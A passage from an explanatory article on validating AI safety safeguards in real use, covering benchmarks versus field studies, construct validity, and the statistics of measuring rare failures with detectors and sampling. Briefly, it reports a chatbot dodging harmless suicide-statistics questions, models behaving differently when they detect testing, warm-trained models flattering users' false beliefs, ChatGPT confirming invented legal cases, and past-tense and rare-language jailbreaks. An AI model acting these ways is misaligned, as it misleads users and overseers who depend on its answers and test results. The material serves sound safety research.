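# Field validation of AI safety methods: testing safeguards in real use

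## What it means to validate a safety method in the field

Field validation of an AI safety method means testing it with the people, tasks and conditions for which its developers intend it. A safety method is anything developers add to or change in an AI system to make it less harmful. Examples include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, giving it a guardrail prompt (standing instructions that it receives before the user writes anything), using a risk classifier (a separate program that scans messages for signs of danger) and having a person check the replies. A safeguard is a safety method that a company has built into a particular product.

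Developers usually judge these methods on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts with a scoring rule and no real users. Benchmarks have become a primary source of evidence on whether a model is safe and ready for release, according to *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026).

Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, illustrates what a benchmark score can leave out. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) tested Ash's language model on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly unsafe requests. It responded appropriately in nearly 100% of cases, as did the six general-purpose models they tested beside it. In the product's real conversations, however, they came across a user who wrote about self-harm in a private code. Shapes and symbols stood for things such as a scar, and colours for the level of danger: black for "intensely thinking of it",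 red for "about to do it". When the user later wrote only in shapes and colours, Ash's risk classifier did not trigger, but the language model recognised the code and gave the user crisis resources.

SimpleSafetyTests contains only unambiguous requests, so it could not have predicted this. The researchers had also run the benchmark on the language model without the classifier, so the near-perfect score did not cover the classifier, which missed the code that the language model caught.

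Red teaming is a deliberate search for failures in which people or automated systems act as attackers, adapting their prompts to make the target system misbehave. It is good at finding what can go wrong but poor at measuring how often it does. If a red team breaks a safeguard in three attempts out of ten, that does not mean 30% of ordinary conversations go wrong, because ordinary users are not trying to break anything. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low, and that results depend on the team's membership, its instructions and the number of attack rounds.

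The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes verification from validation in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025). Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it meets the requirements of its intended use. Validation therefore requires knowledge of the users and their circumstances. If the specification had been "refuse the requests in SimpleSafetyTests", Ash's model would have easily passed verification, but that result would not have shown whether Ash protects a person who writes in coded language. The definitions are still unsettled. In August 2026, with the draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), NIST was again inviting comment on how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

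*EMPATH* (2026), a safety benchmark for emotional-support chatbots, scores the deployed conversational system instead of the bare model, so the test would include a classifier like Ash's. Testing the complete product comes closer to validation but falls short of it, because a benchmark doesn't involve real users.

### Three questions for a field study

How often a system fails in real use depends on how often a given situation arises and how often the system mishandles it. Suppose that one conversation in 100 touches on self-harm, and that a chatbot mishandles one in 20 of those. Then one conversation in 2,000 goes wrong. The first rate, called the prevalence, can only be estimated from real traffic. A benchmark might provide an estimate of the second, but only if its prompts resemble what users write.

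Field validation should test whether the safety method itself reduces failures. The method's effect is p₀ − p₁, where p₁ is the failure rate with the method and p₀ is the rate the same system would have had without it. Observing a live product gives only p₁. A product may fail rarely because its classifier works well or because its language model would have handled nearly every case anyway, and an outside observer can't tell which. To estimate p₀, researchers need a comparison in which the method is absent and everything else stays the same.

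*SAFE-Teen* (2026), from the evaluation company Vals AI and Stanford University, made a comparison of this kind by running 18 chatbots through 32,555 simulated conversations with adolescents, with and without a system prompt written with teenagers in mind. Since the chatbots and scenarios were the same in both conditions, a consistent difference between them would suggest that the prompt had an effect. However, the teenagers were simulated, and their behaviour affected the results considerably. Without the prompt, failures to keep to safe limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when the simulated teenager pushed back on an answer, and this pattern held for more than 80% of the chatbots. The accuracy of any estimate of the prompt's effect therefore depends on how closely the simulated teenagers resemble real ones.

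A comparison also needs a test that the system sometimes fails. Stamatis and colleagues ran GPT-5 on SimpleSafetyTests with and without a prompt that stressed safety. The model scored close to 100% either way, so there was almost no room for improvement, and we cannot tell from this result whether the prompt works.

A safeguard can work exactly as designed and leave the user no better off. Suicide-risk safeguards, for example, are usually judged by whether the chatbot offered a crisis line. *EMPATH* describes how a chatbot can pass a fixed benchmark and still keep repeating one emergency number to a user who is asking for any other option. Each of those messages counts as a success, even though the user may close the app. Stamatis and colleagues state that they studied safety behaviour, not clinical benefit, and call for research into how safety interventions affect whether people stay engaged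 and seek help. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) calls this concern with downstream effects consequential validity, and describes it as underdeveloped in tests of models alone.

### Why a study of a whole product seldom isolates one method

Most field studies examine a product as its users meet it, with all its safeguards running. This is the right way to measure a failure rate, but it does not show how much any single safeguard contributes. Ash, for example, uses a language model specially trained to recognise suicide risk and offer help. A separate classifier reads the same messages and, when it confirms a risk, displays a banner with crisis resources and switches the chatbot into a mode with closer monitoring for up to five turns. A user in danger may therefore get help from the model, the banner or both. Removing the classifier would take away the banner and also change how the product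 handles the rest of the conversation, so researchers cannot calculate the classifier's contribution by subtraction.

Engineers normally split complicated software into units, test each one, and then test how they work together. NIST explains that this works badly for AI because a model's behaviour is hard to predict, which makes its influence on the components around it hard to predict too. A part that performs well in one evaluation may also perform differently once people interact with it in other ways.

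Comparing rival products does not solve this problem, because two chatbots differ in their training, prompts, interfaces and users, and any of these differences could account for a gap in failure rates. When Stamatis and colleagues compared Ash with general-purpose models on benchmarks, they ran every model without its product's safeguards, and they state that the comparison does "not isolate product-level safety contributions on either side". A before-and-after comparison within one product is somewhat better, but companies tend to change several things at once, and the users change too.

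Isolating the effect of a safety method would require randomly assigning users to two versions of a product that differ only in that method. For a suicide safeguard that is already running, this would mean switching it off for some users, which few developers or ethics boards would accept. Testing a new safeguard on top of the existing ones is easier to defend, but it only estimates what the new safeguard adds when the others are already in place.

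### Construct validity and external validity

Even a well-designed comparison can mislead if the score measures the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it for benchmarks as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the target phenomenon.

One test that Stamatis and colleagues repeated, for example, measures how often a model directly answers 30 questions about suicide, which clinicians had graded by risk. Ash never directly answered the five questions in the "high" category. But on questions rated very low risk, it answered directly only about 5% of the time, compared with 100% for three versions of GPT-5. The lower-risk questions include how many people in the United States die by suicide each year. Labelling this score "safety" would reward a chatbot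 for dodging harmless questions. The researchers don't label it that way, and note that low directness might reflect careful judgement of risk, a cautious policy or indiscriminate avoidance.

Researchers can test construct validity. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compares licensed clinicians' ratings of simulated conversations with those of VERA-MH, an automated score for how chatbots handle suicide risk. Researchers can also check whether tests with similar names agree. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* compares five harm benchmarks on 13 models. The safest and least safe models kept their places, but fine-tuned models (those given further training for a particular purpose) changed rank considerably from one evaluation set-up to another, so the scores must partly reflect the set-up. Repeating a test does not expose this sort of flaw because, as *EvalSafetyGap*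 (2026) points out, a benchmark can return the same score every time while missing part of what it is supposed to cover.

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity. Alignment benchmarks, the category closest to safety, often targeted concepts with disputed definitions, such as "harmlessness".

External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, settings and times. For example, developers may correctly find that a safeguard works in English, but that result may not extend to users who write in other languages. Bengio and colleagues report that users can sometimes get past safeguards by writing in a language that was uncommon in the model's training data.

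Field studies have better external validity than benchmarks, but their findings may still not generalise. The Ash conversations came from users who had agreed to share their data for research, and these users may differ from others in how distressed or trusting they are. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) relay a similar caution from the developers of Clio, a tool for analysing how people use a chatbot, that its findings may not apply to systems with other capabilities and users. Using real conversations does not fix poor construct validity either. Researchers could count how often crisis-line numbers appear in a million real chats and still learn little about whether anyone was safer.

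### Study designs, in order of closeness to real outcomes

Researchers have five main designs to choose from. They are listed below by how directly they measure real outcomes, from least to most, and not by quality. A developer with an unreleased model has no user conversations to audit, and a trial that measures depression scores may have far too few participants to catch a rare failure. The methods are also new, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (November 2026) still calls for work to establish which questions this kind of real-world testing can reliably answer.

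Tests with recruited users come first. *Reality Check* (2025) describes field testing as observing people as they use an AI system under semi-controlled conditions over several sessions. This can reveal misunderstandings and unusual turns in conversation that single-prompt benchmarks miss. When NIST (2025) tested the same applications with scripted prompts, red teaming and field testing, the risk scores differed between methods. Field testing of this kind cannot establish how often failures occur in ordinary use, because the researchers pick the participants and usually the tasks.

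To replay conversations, a developer has an unreleased model write new replies to past exchanges from a live product. The developer learns how the model responds to what real people wrote, but not how those people would have responded to its new replies.

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of users, monitors what happens and then widens access. Staging can expose failures that nobody thought to test for while few people are at risk, though monitoring will miss any failure its detectors don't pick up. Rao and colleagues drew on workshops where practitioners complained that it is often unclear what to monitor and how. If the company chooses at random which users get the new version, the release is also an experiment that can show whether the change made a difference.

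In a conversation audit, reviewers examine a sample of real conversations from a deployed system. If the sample includes conversations that the product's detectors did not flag, reviewers can estimate how often the safeguards fail, including failures the company would otherwise have missed. They cannot see what the user did after closing the app, or what would have happened without the safeguard.

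A randomised controlled trial assigns people or groups to different conditions by chance and compares outcomes such as symptoms or exam results. It is the most direct way to find out whether the thing under test makes people better off. But it measures only the effect of what differs between the groups. If one group gets a chatbot and the other gets a place on a waiting list, the trial estimates the effect of the entire chatbot but not how much its safeguards contribute. To measure the effect of a safeguard, researchers have to give both groups the chatbot and only one of them the safeguard.

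## Why benchmark results fail to carry over to real use

Tests that developers run before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky an AI system will be in practice. Bengio and colleagues call this the evaluation gap. One of their examples is a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous replies across more than 300,000 real interactions. They also point out that tests before release cannot cover every way a system might fail. For instance, researchers have got past safety training by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense.

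Developers can fix some causes of the gap between benchmark results and real use by writing a better benchmark, but others remain however good the benchmark is, because they come from leaving out the user.

### Prompts in the wrong proportions

A benchmark's overall score depends on its mix of prompts, and that mix rarely matches what users write. A designer might include 100 prompts about self-harm and 100 about violence because both matter, although one of them comes up far more often in real conversations. The failure rate in real use depends on those frequencies:

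field failure rate = sum over situations of (prevalence × failure rate in that situation)

The situations must not overlap, or the sum will count some failures twice.

Suppose that situation 1, perhaps a question about the dose of a common medicine, comes up in 2% of conversations. Situation 2, perhaps a user describing a plan for suicide, comes up in 0.01%. Two models handle them differently:

| | Model A | Model B |
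|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in situation 1 | 1% | 5% |
| Failure rate in situation 2 | 50% | 5% |
| Average with equal weights | 25.5% | 5% |
| Situation 1 failures per 100,000 conversations | 20 | 100 |
| Situation 2 failures per 100,000 conversations | 5 | 0.5 |
| All failures per 100,000 conversations | 25 | about 100 |

A benchmark with the same number of prompts for each situation would make B look five times as safe as A, even though B would fail four times as often as A in use.

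However, A would mishandle ten times as many suicide plans. Suppose that mishandling a suicide plan is *w* times as bad as mishandling the dosage question. The harm per 100,000 conversations is then 20 + 5*w* for A and 100 + 0.5*w* for B, so B does less harm only if *w* is more than about 18. If *w* is 100, the harm is 520 for A and 150 for B.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and applied this kind of weighting to published results for 20 models, most of them from 2024. For each model, it multiplied the share of harmful requests in the AIR 2024 benchmark that the model did not refuse by how often such requests appear in WildChat, a collection of about a million real interactions with ChatGPT.

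Claude 3 Haiku, for example, refused 81% of the benchmark's requests for sexual content and 85% of those involving violence or extremism. These rates look similar, but sexual content was about seven times as common in WildChat. The estimated exposure was therefore about 1,150 per 100,000 queries for sexual content and 120 for violence and extremism. For self-harm it was about 1. (These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text attaches the largest one to violence and extremism, which can't be right, because it exceeds the share of queries on that subject.)

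The weighting can change the ranking of models across categories, although Yu and colleagues state that it preserves the ranking. It does so within a category, where it multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number. When the four categories count equally, Claude 3 Opus refused 85% of requests and the smaller Llama 3 model refused 83%. But Opus refused fewer of the requests for sexual content, by far the most common category. Adding up the weighted estimates gives about 2,000 exposures per 100,000 queries for Opus and 1,370 for the Llama model, so the ranking reverses.

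These are rough estimates. As Yu and colleagues acknowledge, WildChat is not a representative sample of conversations. Reweighting also cannot help if the benchmark's prompts are more blatant than what users write. And some replies that aren't refusals are harmless.

Exposure also depends on how many people use each product. Yu and colleagues built a small demonstration benchmark on mental health conversations with American teenagers. In scenarios about a suicide attempt that led to injury, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 both gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for the OpenAI model, mainly because the researchers put its reach among teenagers at 59%, compared with 3% for Anthropic's. This estimate could help a regulator decide where to look first, but it doesn't mean that either model is safer for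 a given teenager.

Severity is harder to estimate than prevalence. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels on principled grounds. For the teenage benchmark, the researchers took four levels of urgency from a clinical assessment tool and used expert judgement to turn them into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. The most urgent cases therefore count ten times as much as the mildest cases with a nonzero weight. The choice of weights can decide which model looks safer. In the example of models A and B, A would look safer with a ratio of ten and B with a ratio of 20.

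The formula also leaves out situations nobody has thought to list. Yu and colleagues classified 81% of the benchmarks as testing only known risks, usually with prompts fixed in advance. Only two tested for entirely unforeseen behaviour.

### Questions without a person asking them

Most benchmark questions include nothing about the person asking. Real users may be upset or already believe something false. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* that these details can make a considerable difference.

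Researchers trained five language models to sound warmer, using about 3,700 replies from real chatbot conversations. GPT-4o had rewritten the replies in a friendlier style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts unchanged. The researchers then asked the original and warm versions of each model the same questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

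On plain questions, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the researchers added a sentence expressing the user's sadness, and it was 12.1 points when the message contained both an emotional cue and a false belief. In the researchers' illustration, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

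The abstract gives the increase in errors as 10 to 30 percentage points. The average increases in the results are smaller, at roughly 5 to 12 points depending on the test and what the user disclosed, so the abstract's range seems to describe the worst-affected models and conditions.

Standard benchmarks showed little sign of the problem. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on tests of mathematics and broad knowledge, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the broad knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who ran only these tests could have concluded that the warm models were as safe as the originals.

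To check whether the extra training caused the errors regardless of its style, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, neutral tone. These models' error rates ranged from 13 percentage points lower than those of the original models to 3 points higher, which suggests that the warmth caused the errors.

Ibrahim and colleagues found the errors without deploying anything, using question sets that developers already have. Bengio and colleagues take this study to imply that some harms surface only during deployment, but it is better evidence that one set of tests can miss a problem that another reveals. Ibrahim and colleagues also caution that messages combining personal disclosure, emotion and a factual question may be rare in practice, in which case their tests would overstate the risk. Settling this would require data on how common such messages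 are.

Real users choose what to ask, what to leave out and what to do with the answer, and adding a sentence about sadness to a test prompt does not reproduce those choices. They can lead to poor results even when a chatbot scores well, as happened in an Oxford trial when members of the public sought medical advice from chatbots that had performed well on their own. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes an American court case in which lawyers relied on six judicial opinions invented by ChatGPT because it had confirmed that the cases existed. A benchmark could have measured how often ChatGPT invents cases, but not whether lawyers would trust it to check its own work.

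### Single turns instead of conversations

Yu and colleagues found that 68% of safety benchmarks test how a model replies to a single message. In real use, a person may talk to a chatbot for hours and reveal a danger only gradually.

A low failure rate per reply can also become a high failure rate per conversation. If a chatbot mishandled 1% of its replies at random, about 40% of conversations with 50 replies would contain at least one failure. In practice, failures probably cluster in difficult conversations, which would lower the figure, but a single-turn benchmark can't test whether they do.

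Safeguards may also weaken or change as a conversation grows. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that refusal rates shifted by 30 to 70% once the text in front of a model exceeded 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The paper also describes how a safeguard can fail without an attacker. When a conversation outgrows the amount of text that a model can take in, the software may summarise the earlier parts and leave out a safety instruction such as "confirm before acting". A single-turn test cannot reveal this failure because it has no earlier conversation to summarise.

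Developers can write longer tests, but what a user writes next depends on what the chatbot has just said. In a test with a fixed script, the user's later messages may make no sense as answers to a new model's replies. Simulated users, like the teenagers in *SAFE-Teen*, can answer each reply but may not respond as real people would.

### A score in place of the outcome

Benchmarks score what a model writes rather than its effects on people, which are what matter for safety. Yu and colleagues describe how designers reduce an abstract idea such as safety to a set of prompts, and then reduce the replies to a number. For 79% of the benchmarks, the main or only result is a pass or fail rate. The link between such numbers and harm is usually untested. For example, halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm to its users.

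Safety benchmarks can also rank the same models differently. Li and colleagues tested 12 models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using software tools. Agreement between the four rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). Some disagreement is reasonable because the benchmarks cover three kinds of risk, but a model's rank on one was almost no help in predicting its rank on the others.

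Mondal and Bhardwaj collected 28 cases from education, healthcare, software engineering and law in which they argue that a good score hid a poor result. They identify three ways in which this happens:

- **The score measures the wrong thing.** An algorithm for allocating extra healthcare predicted patients' costs instead of their needs. Among patients with the same risk score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients whom the system enrolled automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.
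- **The test ends too early.** Students may complete more work with an AI system's help and still be unable to do it alone later.
- **An average hides a group that does badly.** Personalised learning software can raise average test scores while helping weaker students much less than stronger ones.

The collection does not show how common such cases are. Mondal and Bhardwaj do not explain how they found or chose the cases, and they list only those in which the score and the result diverged. Someone looking for successful predictions might also have found 28. The count itself is uncertain, since the paper elsewhere refers to 25 cases and to 24.

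The cases are also of uneven quality. Several, including the healthcare algorithm, a tool for predicting reoffending and a study of false alarms in intensive care, do not involve generative AI. One entry describes no deployment, only an inference from research on memory that AI-written summaries "plausibly" weaken long-term retention. In another, the paper's main text states that a hospital's sepsis warning system missed 67% of cases, but the appendix describes the system's performance in the same outside evaluation as "high or reasonable".

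Mondal and Bhardwaj conclude that the gap between benchmark results and real use is systematic rather than anecdotal. Their evidence supports the weaker claim that this gap can arise in several fields for similar reasons.

### Tests that wear out

A benchmark can also become less useful over time. Bengio and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when many models score near the top, because it then no longer distinguishes well between them. GPT-5, for example, scored nearly perfectly on SimpleSafetyTests, with or without a safety prompt. Once a benchmark's prompts are online, they can end up in the training data of later models, which may then do well on those prompts without being any safer on new ones. Some models also detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

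People who build benchmarks know about these problems but often do not act on them. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026. One argued that a prompt is valid only until its author shares it with someone, and he estimates an expiry date for each dataset he publishes. He regularly updated his benchmark, but the other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to.

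The developers blamed the cost and a lack of incentives. One had intended to maintain his benchmark but never learned whether anybody was using it. Another, who worked on mental health, needed new data that was hard to obtain. He had already struggled to build the original benchmark, because even clinical psychiatrists found it hard to agree on what counted as harm. They needed group training sessions and several rounds of labelling before their ratings matched.

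The interviewees hoped that safety benchmarks would help people measure progress, compare models and hold companies accountable. But those in industry did not describe using published benchmarks to evaluate their own companies' systems. They relied on red teaming, user logs and user feedback, and continually revised these internal evaluations. One interviewee thought that companies often publicise safety benchmarks as part of a public relations campaign. Another worried that the scores give developers a false sense of safety.

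The study had only five participants, found mainly through the researchers' professional contacts and social media, so it cannot show how widespread these practices are. The participants were also describing their own work and may have wanted to appear competent. But their accounts suggest that published benchmarks go out of date because their maintainers seldom see companies' logs, which would show how users' messages are changing.

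### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks are still useful, mainly because researchers can repeat them under the same conditions. Ibrahim and colleagues could attribute the extra errors to warmth because every version of a model answered the same questions.

Benchmarks are also cheap enough to run after each change to a model, and developers can use them before anyone is at risk. Mondal and Bhardwaj point out that monitoring a live product detects harm only after release. They accept that benchmarks are useful for quick development work and for tracking capabilities when little is at stake. For systems whose use has serious consequences, they consider a good score necessary but not sufficient.

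Rare dangers are perhaps the best argument for benchmarks. If a danger arises in 0.01% of conversations, a company would need about a million conversations to see 100 examples. A benchmark designer can write 100 prompts in a few days and can include dangers that no user has yet encountered. It would be reckless to wait for real users to request help building a weapon before testing how a safeguard responds.

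This advantage complicates one of the remedies that Yu and colleagues suggest, sampling prompts in proportion to how often they occur in real use. The overall score would be easier to interpret, but a benchmark of 10,000 prompts would contain only one example of a situation that occurs in 0.01% of prompts. Their other suggestion, to report prevalence-weighted estimates alongside the raw rates, avoids this problem. Developers can test each situation with as many prompts as they need, then apply the weights and update them as the users change.

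## How much data it takes to measure a rare failure

Rare failures matter when a system has many users. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply. The model would produce one harmful reply a day on average, but a test of 10,000 queries would have only about a 1% chance of finding one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) explains that users' queries often outnumber a developer's test queries by orders of magnitude, so a model can pass its tests and still fail after release.

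### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose reviewers read *n* randomly chosen conversations and find no failures. The true failure rate, *p*, may still be above zero. If the conversations are independent of one another, the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

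p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. By this rule, 3,000 conversations without a failure show that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. Showing that it is probably below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 conversations without a failure.

Doctors have long used the rule to interpret studies in which nothing went wrong. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for reading reports of more than 30 patients operated on without complications. The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug trials. If only 150 of the 3,000 clean conversations came from teenagers, the bound for teenagers would be 2%.

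The rule bounds failures as a share of all conversations, and that share can be low simply because danger is rare. If 0.1% of conversations involve a risk of suicide, a sample of 3,000 will contain about three of them. A chatbot that handled all three well could still fail in up to 63% of such conversations. This bound comes from solving (1 − p)³ = 0.05, because 3/n is too crude for so few cases. The 0.5% bound that Stamatis and colleagues calculated from 600 random Ash conversations is also a share of all conversations.

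To show that a chatbot mishandles fewer than 1% of conversations that involve suicide risk, reviewers would need to check about 300 such conversations and find that it handled all of them well. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, reviewers would need about 600,000 messages to find 300 with such signs.

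Discovering an unfamiliar kind of failure takes even more data, because reviewers may not recognise a pattern from one example. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) assumed that their audit of ChatGPT traffic would detect any new type of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in a sample of about 700,000. They also allowed for up to ten new types and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any. The lowest rate they could reliably detect was therefore 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000, which is nearly seven times the bound that the rule of three gives for the same sample.

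### When the detector misses failures

300,000 conversations are too many to read by hand, so companies use automated detectors, often an LLM judge (a language model that labels or scores conversations). A detector's sensitivity, *s*, is the share of failures that it flags. The chance that a conversation contains a failure that the detector flags is p × s, so if the detector finds no failures, the bound rises to 3/(ns). With a sensitivity of 50%, a bound of 1 in 100,000 takes 600,000 conversations instead of 300,000.

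Sensitivity is hard to measure when true cases are rare. Stamatis and colleagues report that their LLM judge flagged all six cases that clinicians confirmed in a random sample, but the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%.

A detector can also have almost no sensitivity to the failures that matter. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automated quality gate failed none of 100 test conversations, although human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them. The gate responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks. An LLM judge had often described the defects in its notes, but the developers had not connected its scores to the gate. If *s* is zero, 3/(ns) has no finite value, and a clean record of any length gives no evidence that failures are rare. For this reason, *Systematic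 reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to check how thoroughly researchers looked for harm when they report that a treatment caused none.

### Why most alarms are false

A detector's specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. When nearly all conversations are harmless, even a detector with 99% specificity can raise far more false alarms than there are true cases, because it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless conversations. The table shows how a detector with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity would perform on 100,000 conversations.

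| Prevalence | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |
| 1% | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 1% |

The share in the last column is the detector's positive predictive value. It depends on prevalence, so developers cannot take it directly from a test set in which they chose the proportion of cases. On a test set with equal numbers of cases and non-cases, 99% of this detector's alarms would be true.

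Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of medical research in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*. They reviewed 53 studies and then calculated how a fairly good algorithm would perform in different populations. In a population where 2% of people die by suicide within a year, 17% of its alarms would be correct. In the general population, where about 0.01% do, only 0.1% of its alarms would be correct. A chatbot's detector may well be more accurate than these algorithms, because recognising what someone has written is easier than predicting what they will do, but low prevalence would still reduce the share of its alarms that are correct.

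A detector with a low predictive value can still be useful, because the consequences of a false alarm depend on the response. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* describes an economic analysis of primary care in the United States, which found that a safety plan and a telephone call would be cost-effective if at least 0.8% of alarms identified someone who would attempt suicide. A more expensive course of therapy required at least 1.7%. By the same logic, a chatbot can show a crisis banner on weak evidence but should need much stronger evidence before it alerts the emergency services.

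False alarms also use up reviewers' time. In one batch of Ash conversations, clinicians reviewed 276 that the LLM judge had flagged but the product's classifier had not. They found no sign of suicide risk or self-harm in 231 of them. Stamatis and colleagues raised the judge's threshold for the next batch because the clinicians could not keep up.

### Correcting the count

The number of flags is a poor estimate of the number of true cases, but researchers can correct it if they know how accurate the detector is. If *f* is the share of conversations flagged, *c* the specificity and *p* the true share of cases, then:

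f = s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)

p = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for LLM judges. In the table's third row, the detector flags 1.094% of conversations, and the correction recovers the true prevalence of 0.1%.

The estimated prevalence depends heavily on the specificity. If researchers estimate specificity at 99.1% instead of 99%, the estimated prevalence doubles to 0.2%. If they estimate it at 98.9%, the estimated prevalence falls below zero. To measure specificity to within 0.1 percentage points, they would need experts to label about 38,000 harmless conversations. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when s + c − 1 is small, which happens when a detector does little better than chance.

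### Two-stage review

Companies can avoid much of this problem by screening every conversation with a low-cost detector and having experts read only the ones it flags. In the example with a prevalence of 0.1%, the experts would read 1,094 conversations instead of 100,000 and confirm 95 true cases.

The detector would also have missed five cases. To estimate how many it misses, experts have to read a random sample of the unflagged conversations too, and that sample needs to be large. If they read 1,000 of the 98,906 unflagged conversations and found no cases, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.3% on the share that are missed cases, or almost 300 conversations. The detector's sensitivity could then be as low as 24%. To lower the bound to ten missed cases, experts would have to read about 30,000 conversations, again finding none.

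Experts can get a more precise estimate from the same effort if they concentrate on conversations that the detector nearly flagged. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes a method of this kind for comments that a platform has left visible. A classifier sorts the comments into bins by score, people label a random sample from each bin, and the researchers weight each bin's results by its size. A weak classifier makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, because people decide the final labels.

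### Oversampling risky conversations

By the same principle, researchers can pick each conversation with its own probability, if they know that probability and it is never zero. They then weight each conversation they read by one divided by its probability, so a failure that had a 1 in 50 chance of being picked counts as 50 failures.

Suppose that 100,000 conversations contain 100 failures, and that 80 of these are among the 1,000 conversations with the highest risk scores. A simple random sample of 2,000 conversations would contain about two failures. If reviewers instead read all 1,000 high-risk conversations and a random 1,000 of the other 99,000, they would find about 80. To estimate the total number of failures, they would count each failure from the high-risk group once and each failure from the rest 99 times.

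The estimate is correct on average but can be well off in a single study. Most of the time, reviewers would find no failures among the low-risk conversations and estimate a total of 80. About one time in six, they would find one and estimate 179.

Pinterest uses this approach every day to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, report that favouring items with high risk scores made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample. In their simulation, sampling in proportion to the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Sampling in proportion to the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as sampling in proportion to the score itself, because the few low-scoring items in the sample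 had very large weights.

Williams and colleagues suggest skewed sampling for failures as rare as one in ten million, which would probably not appear in a million replayed conversations. Skewed sampling will not help with a failure that none of the available conversations could trigger.

Researchers can also observe more failures by drawing many replies to each prompt, since a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Angell and colleagues tested one version of Llama on 313 harmful requests. When it answered each request once, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. When the researchers drew 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

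To avoid drawing so many replies, they altered the model's internal activity to make it less safe, collected replies from this version, and weighted each one by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. The results matched those of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) makes failures artificially common and then extrapolates back to the original model. With up to about 1,000 labelled replies, the method could estimate failure rates as low as about 1 in 100,000. Of its 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate.

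Both methods require access to the model's workings, which outside researchers often lack. They also measure failure rates on particular prompts, so researchers would still have to weight those rates by how common each prompt is.

### Why trials need so many people

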